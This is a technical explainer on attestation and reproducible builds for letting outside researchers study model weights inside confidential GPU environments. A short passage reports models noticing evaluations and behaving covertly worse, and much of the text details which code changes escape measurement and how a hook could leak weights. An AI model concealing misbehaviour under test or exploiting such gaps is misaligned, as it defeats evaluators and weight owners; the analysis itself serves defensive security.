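# Attested Software Images and Fast-Changing Research Code in Confidential GPU Environments

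## What a weight owner can check in a confidential GPU environment

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on them. Ordinary encryption covers data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can compute on them, and whoever controls the machine can usually read them then. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. The hardware can also send a remote party a signed report about the enclave. The usual definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that maintains the field's vocabulary.

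AI developers care about enclaves because of model weights, the billions or sometimes trillions of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. But the weights must be unencrypted while the model runs, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not ready for this scale. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noted this limitation in their design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

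An enclave might also let outsiders study a model that its developer will not hand over. This is difficult because an enclave's proof is a hash, a short fingerprint of fixed software, and people who evaluate models or study their internals change their code many times a day.

### The parties and what they hide

The weight owner is the developer whose model is to be used but not disclosed. The outside researcher brings code to run on that model. The operator runs the machine and may be a cloud company, a research institute, the weight owner or the researcher.

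The owner wants to hide the weights and usually the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the model's layers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add activations, the model's internal values during a run, where someone could use them to reconstruct the model. The researcher also wants to keep test questions secret, because questions that leak into training data are no longer a valid test, and some, such as questions about cyberattacks, may be dangerous in themselves. The test method may need hiding too, because a model could be built to recognise the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen cars whose software recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel.

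Let P(owner) be what the owner wants to keep private and R(researcher) what the researcher requires from the owner, and define P(researcher) and R(owner) in the same way. A mutual privacy problem exists when each party requires something the other wants to keep private, so that P(owner) ∩ R(researcher) and P(researcher) ∩ R(owner) are both non-empty. This is often the case in an evaluation. The researcher requires internals that the owner guards, and the owner requires assurance that the researcher is staying within agreed bounds, which may mean watching the researcher work.

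The operator has less to hide, but by default it has the most power. Without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory, as the model developer Cohere warns its customers in its *Security Model*. An honest operator would want to show that it cannot read this data. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chip maker's guidance for running proprietary models on other people's machines, gives the operator a narrow role. The other parties trust it to keep the service available, since it can still switch the machine off, but do not trust it with unencrypted weights, keys or the contents of running memory.

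Outside evaluators currently reach proprietary models mostly through an interface that the owner hosts. This protects the weights well, but evaluators have to rely on the owner's assurance that nobody is logging their questions, and they can examine little besides the model's answers.

### Why researchers ask for the internals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send queries and read outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access includes activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. The paper finds that developers often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, and argues that deeper access would catch dangerous capabilities that querying alone misses.

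Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives a newer reason for deeper access, which is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. When Apollo and OpenAI deleted the model o3's reasoning about being under evaluation, its covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Deleting that reasoning requires more than black-box access but not access to activations. Anthropic's work on its model Mythos Preview is more relevant to activations. Anthropic probed the model's internal state and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo earns money from such evaluations and so has an interest in deeper access, but Anthropic measured those two rates on its own model.

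These proposals all address the risks of deeper access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the defence institute RUSI, lists model theft first among seven security risks. Apollo suggests protected and isolated evaluation environments but leaves the technical details to others.

### From the enclave to the GPU

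The Confidential Computing Consortium defines an enclave as an environment where outsiders cannot view data in use, alter that data, or alter the running code. Outsiders include the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), administrators and the building's owner. The protection has to be in hardware because any software safeguard is only as strong as the layer beneath it. For example, one kernel module can defeat another that isolates a process. Enclaves also disable breakpoints, traces and similar debugging aids, since debuggers make it easy to read memory.

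Early enclaves often held a single small program. A confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, puts a complete virtual computer, including its operating system, inside the sealed area. The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine and gives it processor time, but cannot read its memory. This is convenient for researchers because ordinary Linux, Python and machine-learning libraries run as they would anywhere else. However, all of that software now shares the sealed area with the weights, and a flaw in any of it may expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the operating system and its services as extra attack surface that a smaller enclave avoids.

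Large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory, so the protection must cover them too. In confidential-computing mode, a GPU encrypts its traffic with the processor, blocks outside access to its memory, disables debugging and performance counters, and signs evidence about its state. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists the mode for its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The common arrangement pairs such a GPU with a confidential virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for transfer to the GPU. The GPU then decrypts them in its protected memory. Attaching an ordinary GPU to an enclave is weaker because the weights travel to the GPU unencrypted.

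### Attestation and key release

A weight owner can rely on a sealed machine only if they can confirm remotely that it is sealed and what is inside it. Remote attestation makes this possible. *RFC 9334*, published in January 2023 by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, defines the standard terms. The attester is the machine being checked. It produces evidence, which consists of signed statements about itself, including measurements (hashes of the software it loaded). The verifier checks that evidence against reference values, which are measurements that someone has declared good in advance. A relying party acts on the verifier's result. An endorser, normally the chip manufacturer, vouches that its hardware produces trustworthy signatures. The standard allows any kind of comparison with a reference value, but in practice the term "reference value" usually implies an exact match.

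The attestation result determines whether the key to model weights is released. Trustee, the open-source verifier that NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes, has a service that checks evidence, a service that stores reference values and a key broker that hands out secrets. By default, the broker refuses any request without valid evidence from an enclave.

Suppose the owner of a language model lets an outside team study it on a cloud company's machine. Before the session, the owner encrypts the weights, so that a thief couldn't read them without the key, then puts them in ordinary storage and gives the key to a key service. The owner and the team agree on an image, the packaged software that will start in the enclave, containing the operating system, GPU driver, Python, libraries and the team's own code. The owner reviews the image and records its measurement as a reference value.

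The operator then starts a confidential virtual machine from that image. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, and the hardware measures the software as it loads. Software inside the virtual machine collects the evidence from both the processor and the GPU. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave also creates a new key pair and puts the public key in the signed attestation document, which ties the key to that enclave. The document goes to the key service over a network that the operator may control.

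If the signatures trace back to genuine hardware and the measurements match, the key service encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The operator can relay this message but cannot decrypt it, because the private key has never left protected memory. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU only after it receives this key. If the evidence fails the check or the verifier is unreachable, the session stops with the weights still encrypted.

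### One changed line

The team's code contains a hook, a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. This one copies the activations of layer 20. The morning's results suggest that the feature of interest forms earlier, so a researcher changes 20 to 14 and rebuilds the image, which changes its measurement. When the virtual machine next starts, the verifier has no reference value that matches the new measurement, so the key service withholds the key.

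This assumes that the hardware's measurement includes the research code, but some set-ups measure less. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, which presents a rival design, criticizes the widely used Confidential Containers for attesting only the guest operating system and not the container itself. In that case, the researcher's edit doesn't cause attestation to fail, and the owner learns nothing about the code that reads the model.

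A commercial chat service rarely has this problem. Its enclave program loads a model and answers requests, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that one well-designed loader could serve many models without frequent changes. Their paper does not cover interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, where changing the code is a central part of the work.

Approving a hook unread is risky, even when the only change is to move it from one layer to another. The key service can detect only that the hash has changed. In PyTorch, a library researchers commonly use for such code, a hook on a layer's forward pass receives the layer object along with its input and output, and the layer object carries its weights. A hook that can save activations to a file can therefore save the weights to the same file, or hide them a few bits at a time in what appear to be results. So the owner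 has to know what the code does or limit what it can send out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for both, saying that the owner should authorise the program that touches the weights and be able to audit where the weights go, so that nothing copies or logs them outside the sealed area.

### Genuine, approved, harmless

Attestation supports the claims that the hardware is genuine and that the software is the approved software, but not that the approved software is harmless. Discussions of enclaves often fail to separate these three claims.

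A weight owner can check that the hardware is genuine by verifying a signature that traces back to the manufacturer. This signature is good evidence as long as nobody has extracted the signing key or corrupted the chip before delivery. Published physical attacks on enclave hardware weaken this evidence, and NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from the threats its design protects against. One precaution the IETF standard points to is accepting evidence only from particular devices on premises the owner considers secure, instead of from every device the manufacturer has endorsed.

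A weight owner confirms that software is approved by matching its measurement to a reference value, so the check is only as reliable as the owner's list of those values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack, in which an intruder starts an old image that has a known flaw but that the key-release policy still allows. Anyone who can edit that policy can also add their own image or grant themselves the key.

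Attestation can show a weight owner that the approved software is running, but not that the software is harmless. If the owner approves an image without noticing a hook that writes whole weight matrices to a log file, the image's hash stays the same and every session passes. NVIDIA says confidential computing does not cover a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable code inside the enclave or an application that logs its own data. Public descriptions sometimes omit this limit. When Irregular announced the paper it had written with Anthropic, it wrote that attestation lets the parties confirm that a program "does not copy, duplicate or leak" confidential data. The paper makes that assurance depend on also auditing the source code and showing that the program in the enclave comes from that source.

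Changing the hook from 20 to 14 leaves the hardware as genuine as before and the code almost certainly as harmless, but the software is no longer the approved version, and that alone stops the work. To restore approval, someone has to review the new version or have a reason not to. Reviewing every edit takes time and also shows the owner what the researcher is testing, which is Bucknall and colleagues' objection to schemes in which the owner reads and approves all audit code. Limiting what the code can send out reduces how much the owner has to read, but the researcher needs the activations, and the owner has reason to be careful with those as well.

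## How a change to the code changes the measurement

Moving the hook from layer 20 to layer 14 stopped the work because the team had built its code into the measured image. In other arrangements, the same edit would not have changed the measurement. Whether an edit changes it depends on where the file is stored, which program loads it, and whether that program records a hash of the file before running it.

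### The extension rule

H below stands for SHA-384, the hash function that both Intel and AMD use for their measurements. It turns data of any length into 48 bytes. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output.

A machine loads many pieces of software, and the hardware has only a few registers for recording them, so one register has to stand for a whole sequence. When software on an Intel machine loads a new component e, it hashes e and has the processor extend a register R:

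R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(e))

The sign ‖ joins two values end to end. If the register starts at R₀ and the machine loads a and then b, the register ends at H(H(R₀ ‖ H(a)) ‖ H(b)). Loading b before a gives a different value, H(H(R₀ ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(a)), so the register depends on the loading order as well as the contents.

The register is append-only because the processor offers no way to write a chosen value into it. To hide that b has run, a program would need to find an x for which H(R ‖ x), where R is the register's current value, equals the value on a machine that has not run b. Finding that x would require inverting the hash. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also clears the memory and any key held there.

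Each stage of a boot hashes the next stage and records the hash before handing over control. If an attacker swaps in a kernel that does not record containers, the firmware has already recorded the altered kernel's hash by the time that kernel runs, and the kernel cannot remove it. This chain needs a trustworthy starting point, so the processor itself measures the firmware.

A register holds only the final value, so the machine also keeps an event log, an ordered list of what it recorded. The verifier applies the rule to the log entries and compares the result with the signed register. The log doesn't need protection, because a false log gives a result that doesn't match the register.

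### Firmware, bootloader and kernel

Intel TDX has one launch register, MRTD, and four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Before the virtual machine executes its first instruction, the TDX module (Intel's own code for managing these machines) hashes the firmware into MRTD, which then stays the same for the machine's lifetime. The run-time registers record later stages. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes an open-source system in which the firmware records the virtual hardware (processors, memory and devices) in RTMR0 and the Linux kernel in RTMR1. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, reports that RTMR2 typically records the kernel's command line and the initial ramdisk, a small temporary filesystem that the kernel needs while starting up. RTMR3 is left for events after boot.

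On many systems, the firmware hashes a bootloader, which then hashes the kernel. Other systems have no bootloader and pack the kernel, ramdisk and command line into one file, a unified kernel image, which the firmware loads and hashes in a single step. The boot design affects which measurements each register holds. The security company CENSUS reports in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that when it booted a unified kernel image on Google Cloud, RTMR1 matched the value it had calculated beforehand, while RTMR2 stayed at zero. Reference values are therefore valid only for the boot design that produced them.

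AMD SEV-SNP has a single measurement, which the processor's security firmware calculates at launch. It is also a chain. The specification from AMD has the firmware go through the starting memory in 4-kilobyte pages and compute, for each page p,

L_new = H(L_old ‖ H(p) ‖ d)

where d holds the page's type, access permissions and address. The firmware accepts pages only while the machine is launching, so L never changes afterwards, and SEV-SNP has no counterpart to the four run-time registers. The hypervisor may also mark a page as unmeasured. The chain then records the page's type and address with zeros in place of H(p), which tells the verifier that such a page exists but nothing about its contents.

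In the usual set-up, L covers only the firmware, as Eisoldt and colleagues point out, so checking it doesn't verify the kernel or the Python code. Measured direct boot partly closes this gap. The hypervisor hashes the kernel, ramdisk and command line and writes the hashes into a table inside the firmware's memory, which the launch measurement covers. During startup, the firmware hashes the files it received and compares them with the table. If a malicious hypervisor substitutes another kernel, either the comparison fails because the table still holds the original hash, or L is wrong because the table was changed to match.

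SEV-SNP machines generally rely on a virtual TPM to measure anything loaded after the kernel. A TPM is a security chip with registers that follow the extension rule, and a virtual TPM imitates one in software. Its value to a weight owner depends on who runs it. SEV-SNP can place the virtual TPM in a privileged layer inside the virtual machine, where the hypervisor cannot reach it. But Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a TPM that Google manages, so an owner who relies on it has to trust the operator again. Eisoldt and colleagues found that every major cloud provider keeps control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust.

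The provider's control also causes mismatches unrelated to research code. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, lists the TPM registers for its Continuum product on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The registers covering Microsoft's firmware are not reproducible, meaning that a customer cannot calculate their values independently, and some measurements that Microsoft controls change often. Enforcing them all could lock out the customer's machines when Microsoft makes a change, so Continuum enforces only the stable ones by default. The registers covering Continuum's own bootloader and kernel are reproducible, and the owner would see a change to the image there.

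### Read-only filesystems and container digests

The kernel is small compared with the software a researcher uses. Python, PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries take up many gigabytes on the root filesystem, the main disk image that holds the operating system's files. Hashing all of it at every boot would be slow, and on an ordinary disk it would prove little, because files could change afterward.

Linux's dm-verity feature deals with both problems. When someone builds the image, a tool divides the filesystem into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It packs those hashes into new blocks, hashes these in turn, and repeats until one root hash r is left. With 32-byte hashes, each block of hashes covers 128 blocks below it. A 40-gigabyte image has about ten million block hashes at the bottom, and changing one block changes only five hashes, including r. At run time, the kernel checks each block against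 this tree when it reads it. If someone has altered the block since the build, the check fails and the read returns an error.

Measuring r is then enough. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* presents dstack-capsule, which includes r in the unified kernel image, so r ends up in RTMR1. Zhou and colleagues have the initial ramdisk record the root filesystem in RTMR2 instead. Continuum also mounts its root filesystem read-only with integrity protection. Researchers cannot install packages or save scripts on a read-only root filesystem. Anything that has to change during a session goes into memory or onto a separate disk, and r does not cover either.

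A container packages a program with its libraries. Its image consists of layers, each an archive of files, and a short manifest lists the hash of every layer and of the settings. The image's digest, c, is the hash of this manifest, so changing any file changes its layer, the manifest, and c. People often refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", but a publisher can move a tag to a different image at any time. If an approval names only the tag, it also covers any image the tag points to later.

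The hardware does not itself measure containers, so c appears in the signed evidence only if a measured program records it there. In Zhou and colleagues' design, software in the root filesystem hashes the application images and records the hashes in RTMR3. The owner can trust this software to do the recording because the root hash covers it.

The dstack-capsule team, which overlaps with theirs, decided against this for pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops as a unit. Pods come and go, so the register would keep changing. A verifier would need the complete history of every pod the machine had admitted, and the log would grow without limit. The team instead put the pod's identity into the report's free data field, a 64-byte space that software fills in when it requests a report and that the processor signs along with the registers. A measured agent hashes the pod's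 specification, which includes its images, commands and environment variables, then puts a hash of the result and other identifiers into the field.

The free field avoids the growing history because each report starts afresh. It is weaker in one respect, since the processor will sign anything placed there. AMD states that its firmware does not interpret the field. A hash of the research code in that field is good evidence only if a measured program wrote it and the research code could not have written it itself. In dstack-capsule, the agent fills the field and identifies the calling pod from the kernel's process records, rather than relying on the pod to identify itself.

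### One character in one file

The researcher has tried layer 14 and now wants to try layer 15. Changing the layer number in probe.py, which contains the hook, replaces one character and turns the file's contents from f into f′. A prime marks every value that changes as a result.

Suppose the file is in a dm-verity root filesystem and the machine boots from a unified kernel image u that contains the root hash r. The new character changes one block and the hashes above it, so r becomes r′ and u becomes u′. If u is the only thing the firmware records in RTMR1, that register changes from H(R₀ ‖ H(u)) to H(R₀ ‖ H(u′)). MRTD and RTMR0 stay the same because the firmware and virtual hardware haven't changed. On SEV-SNP, with measured direct boot and r on the kernel's command line, the launch measurement L becomes L′. In both cases, the researcher has to build a new image, restart the machine and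 wait for a new reference value.

The other places where the file might be give different results.

| Where probe.py is | What the edit changes | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only root filesystem | f → r → u | RTMR1 changes | L changes |
| Container image whose digest measured software records | f → layer → c | RTMR3 changes | L stays the same |
| Container image whose digest nobody records | f → layer → c | No change | No change |
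| Writable disk | f | No change | No change |
| Fetched after boot | f | No change unless the fetching program extends RTMR3 | No change |

In the last three rows, the owner receives the same evidence for f and f′. The evidence would also be the same if f′ were a program that copied out the weights.

The exception in the last row could spare researchers a new image and a restart for each edit, but the register accumulates. Google Cloud lets users extend RTMR3 with their own measurements, so a measured loader could fetch probe.py, hash it, extend the register with the hash and then run the file. If RTMR3 held R beforehand, then after f and f′ it holds H(H(R ‖ H(f)) ‖ H(f′)). If the researcher goes back to f, the value becomes H(H(H(R ‖ H(f)) ‖ H(f′)) ‖ H(f)), not the value it had when f first ran. After forty edits, the register depends on all forty versions in order, and no reference value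 written in advance could match it. The owner would have to read the log and judge each entry, which is the objection the dstack-capsule team raised for pods.

The key service checks the registers when the machine requests the key. Extending RTMR3 after the weights are in memory leaves a record that the next verification can find, but the machine still has the weights. A loader of this kind would have to record the code before requesting the key, or the owner would have to accept finding out about the code only after the weights are loaded.

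### Code that the measurement misses

Python is an interpreter, so the operating system treats a script as data. The measured image may contain a copy of Python that the owner has checked thoroughly, but that copy can still open probe.py from a writable disk and run whatever code it contains. Shell scripts and configuration files work the same way. Some saved model files do too, because Python's older pickle format can run code when a program loads a file.

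Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files as programs use them and extend a TPM register with each hash. This can catch scripts on a writable disk if the administrator's policy covers files that programs read as well as files that they execute. The register is hard to check against a fixed value, and Edgeless Systems lists it as not reproducible. One reason to expect this is that the register's value depends on the order in which files are measured, and programs running in parallel open files in a slightly different order each time. A verifier can still use IMA's log of the measured files.

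Even IMA does not measure code typed into a notebook. Researchers who explore a model often work in Jupyter, where they write and run a few lines at a time and look at the output before writing more. Jupyter sends the text of each cell over the network to a Python process that is already running, which executes it from memory, so there is no file for IMA to hash. A researcher can install hooks, read activations and remove the hooks again while every signed value stays as it was at launch.

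GPU programs, also called kernels but unrelated to the operating system's kernel, raise a similar difficulty. PyTorch can generate and compile them while the model is running, to suit the exact shapes of the data, so the compiled code does not exist when the machine boots. This matters less if the owner has measured the compiler and all its inputs, because the output follows from them. But if the input came from a notebook cell, the owner has no record of the input or the output.

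Containers can also go unmeasured when the software that starts them is measured but does not record what it starts. The dstack-capsule team says this is true of its rival, Confidential Containers, because hashing large images into a register would take too long. A measured policy on which containers may start can narrow this gap without hashing every image. Still, attesting the container runtime does not by itself attest the container, so a weight owner should find out whether the attestation covers both.

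All of these cases arise because a measurement identifies software only as it was when it was hashed. On SEV-SNP, an attestation report requested six hours into a session carries the same launch measurement L as one requested in the first minute, even if an attacker has since exploited a flaw and taken over the machine.

### Four attestation levels

In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) use a four-level scale from earlier work to describe how far up the software stack an attestation reaches. AL1 covers the processor and its security engine, and ties the signing key to a genuine device. AL2 adds the platform firmware, including microcode and the code that protects memory and starts the virtual machine. AL3 adds the guest's operating-system kernel. AL4 adds everything else, from system services and language runtimes to the application.

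They say that deployed confidential virtual machines, in their most basic form, reach only AL1 and AL2 and cover only the state at launch. This is true of SEV-SNP measurement by default. Measured direct boot extends it to AL3, and adding a root hash to the kernel's command line extends it to AL4 for the files inside the image. Virtual TPMs and measured boot can also cover selected components at AL4.

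Research code is always at AL4, so an owner who checks only up to AL3 sees identical evidence for every version of probe.py. AL4 also includes the system services, Python and PyTorch, so a set-up may measure all of these and still miss probe.py, which the researcher edits ten times a day. An owner who hears that a system attests "up to AL4" needs to know which files that includes.

In the 2cVM prototype, an agent signs a manifest that lists the participants, their code components and the data each may use. The hardware report's 64-byte field contains a 32-byte hash of the verifier's random challenge and a 32-byte hash of the agent's public key, so a verifier can trace the manifest's signature to the processor. The evidence therefore covers the rules in the manifest. The participants' code arrives later, and the agent checks each component by comparing the interfaces it imports with those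 the manifest allows. As far as this check goes, an edit that doesn't change the imports doesn't change the evidence. Thijsman and colleagues accept this because they rely on the sandbox around each component to control what it can do.

### What the GPU's evidence covers

The GPU signs its own evidence. According to CENSUS, the evidence from an NVIDIA H100 covers the video BIOS (the firmware stored on the card), the fuses (permanent settings made during manufacture) and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU at startup. None of this depends on the researcher's program, so the GPU produces the same measurement records whether it is running a harmless probe or helping to copy the weights.

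The GPU driver is a less obvious gap because it runs on the processor, inside the virtual machine, where it sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. CENSUS found that the GPU's report confirms the firmware that the driver loaded but gives no guarantee about the driver itself. A tampered driver could interfere with the session's setup or encryption. The driver therefore has to be checked from the processor's side, through dm-verity, IMA or something similar. Google Cloud treats driver attestation and device attestation as separate steps. For the driver, it recommends Secure Boot, which loads only GPU drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. The signature establishes where the driver came from, and a measured root filesystem also fixes its exact version.

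CENSUS tried to join the two kinds of evidence in early 2025, on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's attestation service can check the processor and GPU together, but compatibility problems kept that mode from working on Google Cloud, so the team linked the checks by hand. A client sent a random challenge to a server inside the virtual machine. The server created a certificate and requested a processor report containing the challenge and a hash of the certificate. After checking the report's signature and registers, the client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the other end held the same certificate. Over that connection, the server checked that the GPU was in confidential mode and ready, had the GPU attested, and returned a token, which the client validated through NVIDIA's attestation service.

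The client uploaded the workload only after that, so neither report covered it. This is reasonable when the client is protecting its own program and data from the cloud company. But a weight owner would have two valid reports and still not know which program was about to receive the weights. The method also relies on the server to pass on the GPU's evidence honestly, so the processor's measurement has to include the server.

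CENSUS ran its tests on preview hardware, and some of the problems it found may no longer exist. After every reboot, the virtual machine had to switch the GPU into a "ready" state before the GPU would accept work, and this state did not appear in the attestation report. Installing NVIDIA driver version 565 instead of version 550, which the deployment guide specified, crashed the virtual machine's kernel. For the processor, the team could reproduce the MRTD value with a Google tool, but Google had not published the firmware's source code, and Intel offered no way to reproduce the measurement of the TDX module.

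Genuine hardware can also fail the check. Google Cloud warns in its documentation that GPU attestation may report a mismatched measurement record at index 9, and says it is working with NVIDIA on a fix. Rebooting from inside the virtual machine does not help, so the user has to stop the machine completely and start it again. A verifier that compares values exactly cannot distinguish this fault from altered firmware. An owner could tell the verifier to ignore record 9, but would then miss a real change there. An owner who keeps the strict check has to let the researcher restart the machine, which clears the weights from memory, so the machine must go through attestation and key release again even though the code is the same.

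## Tracing a measurement back to source code with reproducible builds

A weight owner checks a measurement by comparing it with a reference hash. The comparison is useful only if the owner knows which software the reference hash represents. People review source code, but the hardware measures the image that someone's build process produced from that code.

Suppose the research team sends the owner the source code for probe.py and everything else in the image, and the owner reads it and finds nothing wrong. The team then builds the image and reports its hash, which the owner records as the reference value. If the team, or an intruder on its build server, added a hook that copies out the weights, the reported hash is that of the altered image, so the altered image passes attestation.

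Attackers have exploited this gap in ordinary software. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) describes how, in 2020, intruders on a SolarWinds build server added code to the company's software updates but not to its source repository. In 2024, an attacker put a malicious file in the archive from which packagers built XZ Utils, a compression tool. The file wasn't in the project's repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed it.

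Poll and Meyer, in *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, point out that reference values often come from a third party who offers no way to check their origin. Their FOSDEM slides give the ideal as an equation:

reference values = f(source code)

If building the same source always gives the same result, anyone with the source can calculate the reference values. Otherwise a customer can confirm only that the values came from the vendor, who could have supplied the hash of a malicious program.

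If only the owner built the image from the team's source, the team would have to trust the owner not to add code that logs the test questions. A reproducible build lets each side check the other. *Lila* (2026) defines such a build as one in which given source, in a defined software environment, reliably produces bit-for-bit identical output on different machines and at different times. The owner and the team each build the image and compare hashes. If the hashes match, neither side has added anything that the other's build lacks, though a corrupted compiler used by both could have altered both builds in the same way. The owner needs the source to do this, which is awkward for a researcher who wants to keep the test method secret.

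Some definitions of reproducibility ask only that two builds behave the same. That is not enough for attestation, which compares hashes.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

If the team builds its container twice from identical files, an hour apart, the two containers behave identically but their image digests c differ. The layer archives record when the build created each file, which changes the layer hashes and therefore the digest.

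In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) list the usual causes of build differences, drawn from earlier research, and add others they found when trying to rebuild enclave software.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A C macro such as `__DATE__` writes the build date into the program | Avoid the macro or set a fixed date |
| Build paths | `__FILE__` and debugging symbols record the folder where the build ran | Build in a fixed folder, or let the compiler rewrite the path (GCC's `-ffile-prefix-map`) |
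| File order | Filesystems list the same folder in different orders | Sort the files before processing them |
| Archive metadata | Archives store owners and modification times | Set them to fixed values |
| Compiler randomness | Some compilers generate random identifiers | Supply a fixed seed |
| Uninitialised memory | The output includes whatever was in memory | Clear memory before using it |
| Embedded secrets and signatures | The builder adds a private key's signature or a new certificate | Send secrets in after attestation and keep signatures out of the measured files |
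| Undeclared inputs | The build downloads whichever version is current | Fix every input by its hash |

Most of these remedies are simple once someone has found the cause, but signatures are harder to deal with. Common signature methods use a new random number for each signature, and Hugenroth and colleagues warn that making this number predictable can leak the private key. If a build signs one component and packs it inside another, as phone firmware builds do with the bootloader, the outer file changes with every build.

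Python can also add timestamps to an image. It saves a compiled copy of each module it loads, and by default that copy contains the source file's modification time, so two images with identical scripts can have different hashes. The builder can leave out the compiled copies or have Python store a hash of the source instead of the time.

### How many enclave deployments outsiders can reproduce

Wilde and colleagues took candidates from the Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces and from a public list of open-source projects for SGX, Intel's older enclave technology for single programs. They kept the 115 that still counted as active and either ran in an enclave or contributed code to one. Of these, 95 used SGX, 15 used SEV-SNP, three used TDX, and two had no specified technology.

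To reproduce a deployment, an outsider needs its source code and a reference to compare the result with, either a published measurement or a released program from which to calculate one. The researchers found that, of 115 deployments, 59 offered source but no reference, seven offered a reference but no source, and 22 offered neither. Outsiders therefore cannot trace the measurements of 88 deployments back to source, which is 77% of the total, although the abstract gives the figure as 80%.

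Wilde and colleagues first followed only the public instructions for the remaining 27 deployments. They compiled 25 and reproduced the measurements of seven. After asking the developers of the other 20 for help, they reproduced three more measurements. Ten deployments were reproducible, or 37% of the 27 and 8.7% of the 115.

The three late successes all depended on undocumented details. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework matched once the team knew which folder Microsoft had built it in. The listed platform for Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX, was Ubuntu 22.04, but its developers had built the release on Debian 11 with particular dependencies, compiler flags and environment variables. Marblerun needed a build configuration that its developers had not published.

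The other 17 did not match even after the team asked for help. Secret Network, a blockchain platform, signs its SGX program with a key it keeps private. Versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server create a new certificate during each build and include it in the measurement. Two projects had dependencies that are no longer available, and the developers of another, Ternoa, could no longer name all of its dependencies. The developers of the remaining 11 never answered, and the cause is unknown.

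Wilde and colleagues investigated two of those eleven by hand. For Mystikos, a system for running Linux programs in SGX, they recovered the original build path from the published program and rebuilt the program at that path, but the measurement still didn't match. The program's hash also changed with the filesystem they built it on. A hash doesn't show which byte differs, so a weight owner whose rebuild doesn't match can't easily tell a leftover timestamp from an added hook.

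### Build systems and research code

Reproducibility varied with the tool that a project used to build its software. The researchers compared rates among the 84 projects that were not academic:

| Primary build system | Projects | Reproducible | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Prebuilt Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Unspecified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

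Nix is a package manager that treats a build as a function of its inputs. It identifies the source, compiler and libraries by hash and runs the build in a sandbox that keeps out other files. Bazel, a general build tool, also sandboxes build steps and tracks the hashes of their inputs. Yocto builds custom Linux systems from versioned components. A Dockerfile is more permissive because it lists commands to run. A command that installs a package, as one developer told Wilde and colleagues, fetches whatever the package server offers that day.

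The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the counts are small. The first row has only seven projects, four of which failed, and one more or one fewer success would change its rate by 14 percentage points. Developers who choose Nix may also already care more about reproducibility, so the tool may not explain the whole gap.

Nix fixes the inputs to a build, but the compiler can still introduce differences in the output. Arko and Asad (2026) stress this distinction between a reproducible environment and reproducible output in *Kettle*. In practice, the output often matches. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes.* (2025) reports on rebuilding old Nix packages and comparing them bit for bit with the original results.

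None of the 31 academic projects was reproducible, and only one provided a reference value. Wilde and colleagues set these projects aside because academic software is often a prototype for which reproducibility matters less. But an outside researcher's code in a confidential GPU environment is also likely to be a prototype, and the weight owner needs to trace its hash to source code. The academic rate may therefore be a better guide here than the commercial rates.

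### Why developers rarely try

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of open-source SGX projects, half of them academics. Only one treated reproducibility as a priority, and that developer's team would not ship a release that failed its reproducibility check. Eight gave it little or no priority. Seven understood "reproducible" to mean that other people could repeat published results or get the same output from the program, while three described getting the same binary from the same source. One developer said that companies know about the problem but don't want to spend staff time on it.

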